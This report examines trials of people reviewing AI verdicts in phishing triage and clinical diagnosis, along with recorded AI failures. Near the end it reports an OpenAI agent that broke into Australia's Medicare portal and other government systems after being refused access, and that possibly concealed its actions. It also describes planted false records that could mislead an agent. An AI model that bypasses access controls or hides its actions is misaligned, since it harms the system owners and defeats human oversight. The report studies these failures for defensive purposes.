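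Under those assumptions, precision had to reach 100%, because an analyst who sees only flagged emails can raise a false alarm only by confirming one of the agent's, and a perfect agent raises none. Precision rose from 42% to 100%, which accounts for most of the F1 gain, while recall rose from 79% to 88%. The agent's perfect score on 11 malicious emails is also weak evidence of its accuracy, since its true recall could be as low as about 74%.

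Bono also calculated results for an agent with 80% precision and recall, which are more useful to a buyer. Analysts still found 5.0 times as many malicious emails per minute, and F1 rose by 48%. When Bono raised the share of malicious emails from about 12% to 20% as well, the factor fell to 3.1. These gains are large, but they come mainly from skipping emails. In the headline case, 83% of the improvement came from not reading emails the agent had judged benign, and 17% came from seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons.

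### What analysts did with the planted errors

The analysts in the Aware group judged all 25 emails, so the trial shows how they responded to each kind of verdict. The table gives the share of judgments that matched the agent's verdict. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its column shows how often analysts would have reached the same answer without them.

| Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group |
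|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

The last row shows the trial's most important result. When the agent wrongly called an attack harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw that verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those working without the agent (about 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52). The difference is too large to put down to chance. The control group missed other malicious emails about as often as these, so these were not especially difficult.

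The same deference helped when the agent was right. Analysts without the agent called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, compared with only 14% for those with it. The table implies that the Aware group judged about 83% of all emails in the queue correctly and the control group about 68%. But analysts with the agent were much worse at catching the attacks it missed, which the overall accuracy doesn't show.

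Some of the analysts' deference to the agent was reasonable, so not all of it should be called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice against other evidence, which researchers have also studied in clinicians. Bono had told the Aware group that the agent's benign verdicts were right 95% of the time, which was true of the queue, and an analyst who knows that should need stronger evidence before overruling one. The planted reasons were also written to fit the emails. Still, the evidence that let five in six control analysts spot the attack was in the same folder.

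When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, 54% of analysts agreed, compared with 48% of the control group who made the same mistake, which is not a significant difference. Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts, and adds that they spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group did. This is plausible, but each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, drawn from a set of five emails. The agent could have made analysts anywhere from about 13 percentage points less likely to about 25 points more likely to confirm a false alarm. Whatever its influence, analysts confirmed more than half of its wrong malicious verdicts, so a hospital that requires an analyst's approval before it deletes an email from every inbox should not expect that step to stop most mistaken deletions.

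### Whether anyone should read the benign verdicts

Bono argues that analysts need not review emails the agent judged harmless. Analysts tend to agree with the agent about these emails, so the review takes a lot of time and adds little protection. The trial's numbers support the claim about time much better than the claim about protection.

Take 100 malicious emails and an agent that catches 80 of them. The agreement rates above give the expected number that analysts identify under three ways of working:

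| Way of working | Found among the 80 the agent caught | Found among the 20 it missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 65.6 | 16.6 | 82.2 |
| Agent, benign verdicts unread | 70.4 | 0 | 70.4 |
| Agent, benign verdicts read | 70.4 | 10.8 | 81.2 |

Recall is therefore about 82% without the agent, 70% if nobody reads its benign verdicts and 81% if analysts read them. (Bono gives 79% for the control group, slightly below the figure that the agreement rates imply.) Analysts who defer too much to the agent still catch about half of its misses. Bono compares them with analysts who have no agent, and they look poor by that standard, but if nobody reads the benign verdicts, none of the misses are caught.

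Bono reports no statistically significant difference in recall between the control group and the arrangement in which analysts did not read benign verdicts, and infers that the productivity gains do not reduce protection. That inference is too strong, because a trial of this size could easily miss a loss that a hospital would care about. One of the trial's stated questions was whether recall would stay within a narrow band of the manual result, such as 3 percentage points either way. The estimated loss was 9 points before adjusting for analysts' experience and 4 points after.

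The time saved is a stronger reason to leave the emails the agent clears unread. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 119 are malicious, the proportion in Microsoft's data. An agent with 80% precision and recall would flag 119 emails and clear 881, including 24 attacks. Analysts who read all 881 would find about 13 of those attacks and wrongly call about 120 harmless emails malicious. The Aware group spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email (the paper labels this figure as seconds, but its totals only add up in minutes). At that rate, the reading would take about 26 hours, or two hours for each extra attack found. The control group's pace works out at about 24 minutes per attack.

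Analysts might catch more attacks if they spent those 26 hours on other alerts. Bono also points out that organisations may have found too few attacks per hour in reported emails to make the work worth staffing. For a small hospital with nobody to read the reports, an agent that leads to 70% of the attacks being found is a great improvement. The planted errors may also make human review look more accurate than it is, because a real agent probably misses the more deceptive emails, which people would miss more often too.

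Based on the trial's figures, the agent would have to catch about 93% of attacks by itself for analysts who skip its benign verdicts to match the recall of analysts working without it. If the control group's recall is 79%, as Bono reports, the threshold is about 90%. Microsoft itself found that the agent catches closer to 80% of attacks.

Analysts reviewing the emails the agent cleared might catch more of its misses if they couldn't see its verdicts. If they caught those misses as often as the control group did, total recall would reach about 87%. They would probably also raise more false alarms, since the control group called 35% of harmless emails malicious. The Blind group, which had the agent's ordering without its verdicts, could have tested this more directly, but Bono does not report how that group did on the planted errors.

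### A larger claim with no known AI errors

The other prominent trial is *Beyond the Hype* (2025) by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association. It compared investigations with and without a product from the company Dropzone AI. According to its announcement (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025), the alliance randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of security work to work with or without the product in July and August 2025. Each person investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to a cloud storage folder and the other about a burst of failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords. Those without the product used standard Amazon and Microsoft security tools, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'*.

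The group with the AI finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. Accuracy meant correctly deciding whether the alert needed further action. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports accuracy of 97% with the AI and 68% without it on the storage alert, and 85% and 63% on the login alert. The advertised gain of "22–29%" is therefore in percentage points. Virtualization Review gives the manual group's accuracy as 86% and 81%, which would shrink the gains to 11 and 4 points. The alliance's figures are more likely to be right because they match the advertised gain.

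The alliance also credits the AI with protecting analysts from fatigue. The alliance scored each investigation against seven expected steps. From the first alert to the second, completeness fell by 29% in the manual group and 16% in the AI group. But there were only two alerts, of different kinds, and the second may have been harder to investigate fully by hand. The alliance treats longer notes as a sign of rigour, but note length is an even weaker measure when one group can draw on an AI's write-up.

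Dropzone AI supported the project and belongs to the alliance. The alliance says that its own researchers analysed the data and that the company had no influence on the content. Dropzone AI calls the study independent, but describes the alliance as its partner in the work on the download page for its *Beyond the Hype*. It also claims there that 94% of "skeptical" analysts became advocates of AI. In fact, participants had rated their attitude to AI in security above 8 out of 10 before they started, and the 94% are those who viewed it more positively afterwards.

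The bigger problem is that the published accounts mention no wrong AI output, planted or accidental. If Dropzone's product reached the right conclusion on both alerts, participants could have scored well by copying it, and the results would not distinguish those who copied from those who checked the evidence. Both alerts had already passed a first triage, and Virtualization Review quotes the report as focusing on cases where people "validate a malicious finding". If both alerts did need action, someone who answered yes to everything would have scored 100%.

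Someone who copies a correct answer can be as confident as someone who worked it out, so the two groups' similar confidence ratings don't show that the AI group avoided relying on the tool too much, although Virtualization Review interprets them that way. The trial is decent evidence that a good AI investigation helps people finish faster and reach the right decision. It can't show what happens when the investigation is wrong, which a hospital needs to know before it counts the analyst as a safeguard.

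### Smaller studies and a year in a university SOC

No independent randomised trial of analysts working with an agent seems to have appeared in 2026. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few experiments have tested how an AI's confidence signals affect analysts' decisions, particularly where one kind of error is much more harmful than the other. Over-reliance on AI was a central concern among the 25 SOC staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026).

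The style of an AI's explanation seems to affect how carefully people check its verdict. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 analysts and 12 graduate students judged simulated alerts with four styles of explanation. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only a confidence level, 71% with a short written reason, 78% when they could see what would have changed the verdict, and 82% with a confidence level and an optional written reason. People read the written reasons quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, had no group without AI and did not report results separately for wrong recommendations, so the study can't show whether any style helps people catch errors.

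Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) reports a study in which master's students with a language model did better at routine work such as spotting phishing. On harder tasks, such as choosing defences against advanced attackers, they sometimes followed the model's wrong suggestions.

Experienced people did better at correcting an AI's draft when they had the full record in front of them. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, asked Google analysts to compare summaries of 50 past incidents. The AI's unedited summaries contained factual errors in 42% of the comparisons, and analysts preferred the human version 61% of the time. When analysts edited the AI's draft first, reviewers preferred the result in 77% of comparisons and the original human summary in 11%. The model,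 Gemini 1.5 Flash, dates from 2024, so the error rate is out of date. The editing result may well stay valid for longer, although a preference for the edited version does not prove the analysts removed every error. The analysts were also working on closed cases and knew their job was to correct the draft.

The closest evidence on current agents comes from the security team of a large American university. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built to investigate alerts and draft the report an analyst must file. It could read logs but not change anything. Six experienced analysts chose when to use it, and did so on 108 real alerts between April and July 2026.

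Analysts reused at least part of the agent's text on 98 of the 108 alerts but kept its verdict on only 72. On 12 alerts, the agent's searches found nothing and analysts filled in the missing details by hand. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address in a draft came from and discovered that the agent had invented it. Banstola and colleagues take such cases as some reassurance that analysts did not trust the agent too much.

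When analysts overruled the agent, they almost always made its verdict less serious. The agent called 30 alerts malicious, and analysts downgraded eight. It was uncertain about 40, of which analysts closed 26 as benign and raised two to malicious. The published totals imply that all 38 alerts the agent judged benign stayed benign. They may all have been harmless, since most alerts are and analysts picked which ones to give the agent. But nobody independently re-examined those 38, so the study can't show whether an analyst would have caught a missed attack among them.

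## Experiments with clinicians given correct and incorrect AI advice

Medical researchers have tested people with deliberately wrong AI advice more often than security researchers have. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, Van Zyl (2026) divides automation bias into commission errors, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss something because the machine did not flag it. A security analyst makes a commission error by deleting a genuine email because an agent called it phishing, and an omission error by overlooking an intruder because no alarm went off.

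The tendency to defer to machines is older than language models. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in hospitals. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). When the software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they did not need. Such readings are terse, so people evidently defer to machines even without a persuasive explanation.

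### Wrong ratings on mammograms

The best-known experiment dates from 2023. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was the work of a new AI system, although no such system existed. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of such studies, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

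| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Nobody rated these images without a suggestion, so part of each gap in the table may exist because correct suggestions helped. The harm from wrong suggestions, compared with working alone, is probably smaller than those gaps. Sánchez adds that real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on the readings.

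Some of this deference may not be specific to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally. A security operations center that replaces the AI's verdict with a senior colleague's could therefore have much the same problem if analysts see that verdict before they look at the evidence.

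Another experiment in Sánchez's review tested omission errors. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (recall) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Readers also spent less time looking at these cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. If so, the missing prompt affected their search as well as their final judgment. The study was small, and the researchers included more AI errors than a clinic would see.

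### Planted errors in a language model's diagnoses

In *Trust or Verify*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) used a randomised trial to test whether trained doctors would catch a language model's mistakes. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and was free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual reference sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. These errors were subtle but meant to be detectable by a trained doctor.

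*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment in which one group of doctors received sound AI advice and another received advice with errors in half of the cases. Graders who did not know which advice a doctor had received gave the doctors' reasoning an average score of 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the second group did as well as the first on the cases without errors, its first-choice accuracy on the flawed cases was nearly 30 points lower than the first group's.

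About 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so making the AI optional did not prevent the harm. The trial could not test whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with three good and three bad recommendations than they would have with none.

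*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' work with and without AI advice. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations on deliberately difficult cases, with a language model playing the patients from a script. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and showed the doctor a changing list of possible diagnoses. In the rest, it produced the same kind of list but the doctor could not see it, so the researchers could count how often doctors reached the assistant's wrong diagnosis without its influence.

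When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time when they could see it and 38.8% when they could not. The difference suggests overreliance, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. The data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease in the odds of a match to about a fivefold increase when the suggestion was visible.

The 38.8% means that, on difficult cases, doctors often made the same mistake as the assistant without having seen its answer. Bono's phishing trial could not reveal this overlap because its errors were planted. When a reviewer and an AI tend to make the same mistakes, a reviewer who is right 80% of the time will catch fewer than 80% of the AI's errors.

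The assistant helped overall. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three best guesses in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, though consultations with it took 10.7% longer. The comparison was biased in the assistant's favour because doctors working without it were not allowed to look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

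### How much correct advice helps

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds). Incorrect advice reduced accuracy below what participants achieved without AI.

The average effect therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that advice raises a person's accuracy by *g* points when it is correct and lowers it by *l* points when it is wrong. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the average gain is

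*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*,

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). With an invented gain of 10 points and loss of 30, the AI would have to be right more than 75% of the time. For security teams, this average has the same flaw as accuracy, since an agent could pass the test on harmless alerts alone while making analysts worse at finding the few attacks.

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial of nearly 106,000 women, described by Sánchez. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two people, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that came to light before the next screening round were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76).

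Good advice does not always improve decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 alongside conventional resources had a median score of 76%, not significantly different from the 74% for the rest. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. But in a trial of 92 physicians summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, those with GPT-4 did significantly better at weighing tests and treatments. Medical Economics reports that highly trained experts are especially likely to override an algorithm, even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are. Training that only teaches people to distrust AI could make this worse.

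The best evidence that clinicians don't simply copy AI advice comes from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese medical centres. Before the consultation, some patients talked to a chatbot, which wrote a report for the specialist with the patient's history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes when patients had used the chatbot by themselves, compared with 4.4 minutes without it.

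Tao and colleagues looked for copying by testing whether a classifier could tell from a specialist's notes if the patient had used the chatbot. The classifier did little better than chance, and they found no significant differences in the diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's text directly.

The classifier result is good evidence that doctors did not paste in whole reports, but much weaker evidence about whether they noticed errors. The classifier could not detect a doctor copying a diagnosis that doctors normally write anyway. The specialists' diagnoses agreed with the chatbot's in 66.7% of cases and rarely contradicted them, and in most of the rest the specialist had written nothing to compare. Sixty-three of the 111 specialists named the diagnostic suggestions among the chatbot's most valuable features, so they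 were clearly using them. The researchers planted no errors because these were real patients.

### When explanations help and when they mislead

Vendors often say that an AI's explanations let people catch its mistakes. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no AI. The others received GPT-4's output, including its mistakes, as a diagnosis alone, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

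| Format | AI's leading diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

(The ranges separate cases in which the accompanying explanation was sound from cases in which it was also wrong.)

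Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors, but the last column gives that conclusion little support. Radiologists who saw the reasoning ended up with the AI's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw no reasoning. Their greater accuracy may have come from accepting more of the AI's correct answers, or from the AI giving more correct answers in this format. When the researchers looked only at cases where the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

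The list of five diagnoses had the worst results, which is surprising because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixating on one. In three of the seven cases where the AI's first choice was wrong, the correct diagnosis was further down the list. Radiologists still tended to choose the top entry, and did so more often when its justification was also wrong. Perhaps the list gave the impression that someone had already weighed the alternatives. These rates come from only four to seven cases per format in which the AI was wrong, and the cases differed between formats, so another set of cases could change the ranking.

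Sánchez plausibly suggests that AI advice helps when doctors can easily check it. In mammography or colonoscopy, the AI marks a spot and the doctor can check it by looking. When a language model gives a diagnosis in fluent prose, checking it takes nearly as much work as making the diagnosis. Sánchez calls this a hypothesis because no trial has tested it directly. But Liu and colleagues report that people defer more to AI answers that are harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

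A useful explanation would cite the log entry behind a verdict and include the search that found it, so that an analyst could rerun the search. An explanation such as "The login is consistent with routine vendor maintenance" sounds like a reason but gives the analyst nothing to check. Even a precise citation has limits, because it directs the analyst to the evidence the agent found and away from evidence it never looked for.

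A warning about a particular answer may work better than an explanation of it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases using ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, both derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They saw the benchmark results and the warnings together, so the trial didn't measure their separate effects. If the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light turns green on a wrong answer, and physicians may then trust that answer even more.

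### When the record itself is wrong

In the experiments above, the planted errors were in the AI's advice, and doctors could compare it with a correct account of the case. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, put errors in the records instead. They inserted one made-up recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries, according to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026). In one, they added advice that a patient with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus should drink cold milk. The researchers also ran tests with common health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by physicians.

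The study appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* and covered 20 language models and 3.4 million prompts, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. HLTH gives smaller figures of nine models and more than a million prompts. *Don't Believe Everything Medical AI Tells You* (Bunch, 2026) reports that the most accurate model, GPT-4o, accepted more than 10% of the fabricated statements and that some others accepted more than half. *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (Reuters, 2026) reports that models accepted errors in discharge notes more often than in social media posts. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, said that AI systems can "treat confident medical language as true by default".

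GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates probably overstate the problem in the best current models. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* found that larger models tended to resist false statements better, though with exceptions.

Checking the output would still be difficult with a better model. Suppose an AI summarises the altered discharge note and includes the advice about milk. A reviewer, human or machine, who compares each statement in the summary with the note will find the advice there and pass the summary. This comparison catches anything the AI invented, such as the false web address that an analyst found in the university SOC study, but not a false statement copied accurately from the note. To catch that, the reviewer needs a source unaffected by the error, such as a treatment guideline or the doctor who wrote the note.

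The same thing could happen with the medication-dispensing server if an intruder who had stolen the manufacturer's account also filed the missing maintenance ticket. The agent would describe the login as approved maintenance and cite the ticket number. The analyst would open the ticket and find that it matched the agent's description, but both would be relying on a document the intruder wrote. Calling the manufacturer on a number the hospital already had could expose the deception.

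This differs from prompt injection because the ticket contains an ordinary-looking false statement, not an instruction to the AI, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would miss it. The problem can also occur without an attacker. If an old equipment list describes a live server as a retired test machine, an agent may dismiss the server's alerts, and anyone who checks that decision against the same list will agree with it.

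### Doctors can examine the patient, and analysts often have only logs

A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis can examine the patient, ask more questions or order another blood test. These provide new evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's output or earlier notes. Security analysts often have only the logs that the AI has already searched, and an intruder may have altered or deleted some of them.

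This difference matters less for most of these experiments. Qazi's doctors had only written cases and Spitzer's radiologists had a short description and scans, so none of them could examine a patient. That put them in a position fairly close to an analyst's, and Bono's phishing trial found the same kind of deference to wrong benign verdicts. People very likely also catch fewer errors in a SOC once they have seen a machine's wrong answer. Tao's more reassuring result is harder to apply to a SOC, because those specialists had the patient in front of them.

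The size of these effects does not carry over to security alerts. In several of the experiments, researchers made the AI wrong in 30% to 50% of cases, and nobody knows how people respond when it is wrong once in several hundred. Rare errors may be harder to catch, since an analyst who has just seen 300 correct verdicts has little reason to question the next one. Every patient in the diagnostic trials also had a condition to find, whereas most security alerts are harmless. Breast screening is a closer match, because the Swedish readers found about five cancers per 1,000 women without AI, similar to the 0.5% base rate in the example SOC.

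Even the screening results apply to tumours, which do not change in response to the AI. But an attacker can test a commercial security product in advance and then use only activity that it classifies as harmless, so a SOC should expect lower recall against a capable intruder than against the attacks in its test set.

A hospital's own security analysts have an advantage over analysts who watch distant networks for many clients, because they can phone the ward and ask whether a nurse really logged in at 2 a.m. This is roughly the security equivalent of examining the patient. It works only if someone answers at that hour and the analyst still sees a reason to call after the AI has judged the login benign.

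Trials also tend to test people who have used the AI for about an hour, but analysts may work with it for years. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share of procedures in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared three months before with three months after, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop. If skills fade in this way, a hospital that relies on analysts to catch an agent's errors would need to test the analysts regularly without the agent.

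## Recorded failures of AI monitoring and AI agents

In many of the experiments, researchers had planted the errors, so they knew which AI outputs were wrong. In everyday use, people usually learn of an AI's error from another source, such as a colleague who looks ill or a search through old logs. That can take months, and people often still disagree about what went wrong.

### A nurse's fentanyl theft at Erlanger Baroness

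Sentri7, a Wolters Kluwer program that looks for signs of staff stealing drugs, missed a nurse anaesthetist's thefts of fentanyl at Erlanger Baroness, the largest hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee. Around 30 June 2025, staff noticed that he was slurring his words and swaying with his eyes closed while on duty in the surgery centre. He failed a drug test, and the hospital fired him. He later told state investigators that he had been taking fentanyl left over from operations since March, once or twice a week at first and daily by June, according to CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it*.

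The hospital then audited his records for those four months. It found about five occasions when drugs were missing and Sentri7 had not flagged the loss. It also found other mismatches between the drugs he took out and those he recorded as discarded. The state nursing board wrote in its order that the software should have flagged these as well.

Five is a small number for someone who stole so often, and the way such software compares records may explain it. Suppose a nurse takes out 100 micrograms of fentanyl and gives the patient 60. If he records nothing about the other 40, the software should flag the mismatch. If he records the 40 as discarded and keeps the syringe, the figures match. Then only a pattern, such as discarding more than his colleagues do, could reveal the theft. Many of the Erlanger thefts may have left matching records, but the software also missed some thefts whose records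 didn't match.

Wolters Kluwer advertises in *How AI software enhances 8 critical monitoring practices for drug diversion* (2024) that AI software monitors 100% of transactions instead of random samples, and lists waste patterns among the things it analyses. The 100% is the share of transactions the software reads, not the share of diversion cases it detects.

The people involved disagree about the cause. The nursing board wrote that Sentri7 was in its "initial learning phase" at the hospital but gave no details. Kristy Drollinger, an executive at Wolters Kluwer, told reporters, speaking generally and not about Erlanger, that the software has no such phase because the company trains it on 9 to 12 months of a new hospital's past data. A company spokesperson declined to discuss the case but said the company remained "confident in our software". Terri Vidals, founder of the consultancy Rxpert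 Solutions, suspects user error because she considers catching this kind of theft "the most basics of basics" for the software.

Jacob Smith, who runs drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, offered another explanation. In his experience, these programs work well in emergency rooms and intensive care but less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently. His explanation fits the known facts best, since the nurse took the drugs after surgery. He and Vidals could both be right, because the hospital could have connected its operating-room records incorrectly. Outsiders can't settle the question, because the hospital never released the written statement it prepared, and two state agencies told reporters that they had no other documents on the failure.

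A 2022 study funded by the National Institutes of Health gives the company's confidence some basis. Researchers ran the program, then called Flowlytics, on two years of records from 10 hospitals to see whether it would find 22 nurses already known to have stolen drugs. It found all 22, from one week to 18 months sooner than people had. *Drugs stolen from hospitals remains a stubborn problem*, a Politico article that Wolters Kluwer has reprinted, reports an average lead of 160 days and accuracy of more than 96%. The study's main author worked for the company that owned the software at the time.

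A system that catches 22 out of 22 thieves could still have a true recall as low as about 85%. More seriously, the researchers could test only on thieves who had already been caught. A nurse whose thefts nobody had noticed would have appeared in the data as honest. Karen Kobelski, a vice president at Wolters Kluwer, told Politico that some thieves record more pain than the patient reports, so that no drug seems to be missing.

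Neither the hospital nor the state has said whether anyone was auditing records by hand before June 2025. The later audit used records the hospital already had, so a similar audit in April might have found the first losses. If Sentri7 was still learning, that was when the hospital most needed manual audits. Without them, it could not have told whether there were no alarms because staff were honest or because the software was missing thefts. Meanwhile, a nurse anaesthetist who by his own account was using fentanyl daily continued to work in surgery.

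### An OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research medical spending in Australia as part of an internal evaluation. Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, publishes statistics through an online portal. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament.

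OpenAI later explained in an email to Services Australia that the agent had found it could send instructions to the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent used this to list files, read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, and create a small test file. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in.

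*OpenAI’s Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the agent also accessed files at Victoria's health department and a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" and kept looking for other routes when a site refused it access.

OpenAI discovered the breach only when it reviewed billions of past evaluation and training runs. Services Australia has a 24-hour security operations centre, but it learned of the breach from OpenAI almost three months later.

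| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive meets Australia's deputy prime minister, and the breach does not come up | 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team reads the email | 84 |
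| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |

(Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States. The meeting on 1 September comes from Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which cites Guardian Australia.)

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It waited at least 29 days after documenting the breach, then wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing. He said employees had treated the breach as a technical problem and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, which cites the BBC. The Australian government then took nine days to tell its own senior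 officials.

The missing check was real-time monitoring of the agent by a person or software. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way the company does not allow. He said these changes let OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about a later break-in within 48 hours. This is the company's own account, and a single quick notification is weak evidence that the alarm catches most such behaviour.

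It is unclear how much the agent saw and whether it tried to hide what it had done. According to OpenAI, the agent opened no patient records, and the government has not published the findings of its own review. In an analysis cited in *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026), the Cloud Security Alliance wrote that the agent appeared to try to hide its actions. OpenAI's email, as published, mentions the test file but no attempt at concealment.

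This agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a product that a hospital buys may be less likely to behave this way. But security agents often run into similar obstacles when they investigate alerts, such as logs they have no permission to read. In an attack, those logs may show what happened. An agent that looks for another way to read them is bypassing the hospital's access controls, as an intruder would.

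### Out-of-date clinic hours at Rush

Rush University System for Health, in Chicago, set up an agent to tell people when its clinics were open. The agent sometimes gave the wrong hours because the published hours were out of date. Jeff Gautney, the chief information officer, told Lubell in *AI is moving fast. Health systems need guardrails* that the agent had repeated exactly what it found, although its mistakes looked like hallucinations, meaning answers that a model has made up. When a clinic changed its hours, staff emailed the marketing department, which emailed the company that ran the website, so updates always took two or three days to appear.

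Rush found the cause itself and has been fixing the process while continuing to use AI. Gautney did not say how many people received wrong hours or how anyone first noticed, and nobody outside Rush seems to have examined the case. His explanation is believable, partly because he blames his own organisation.

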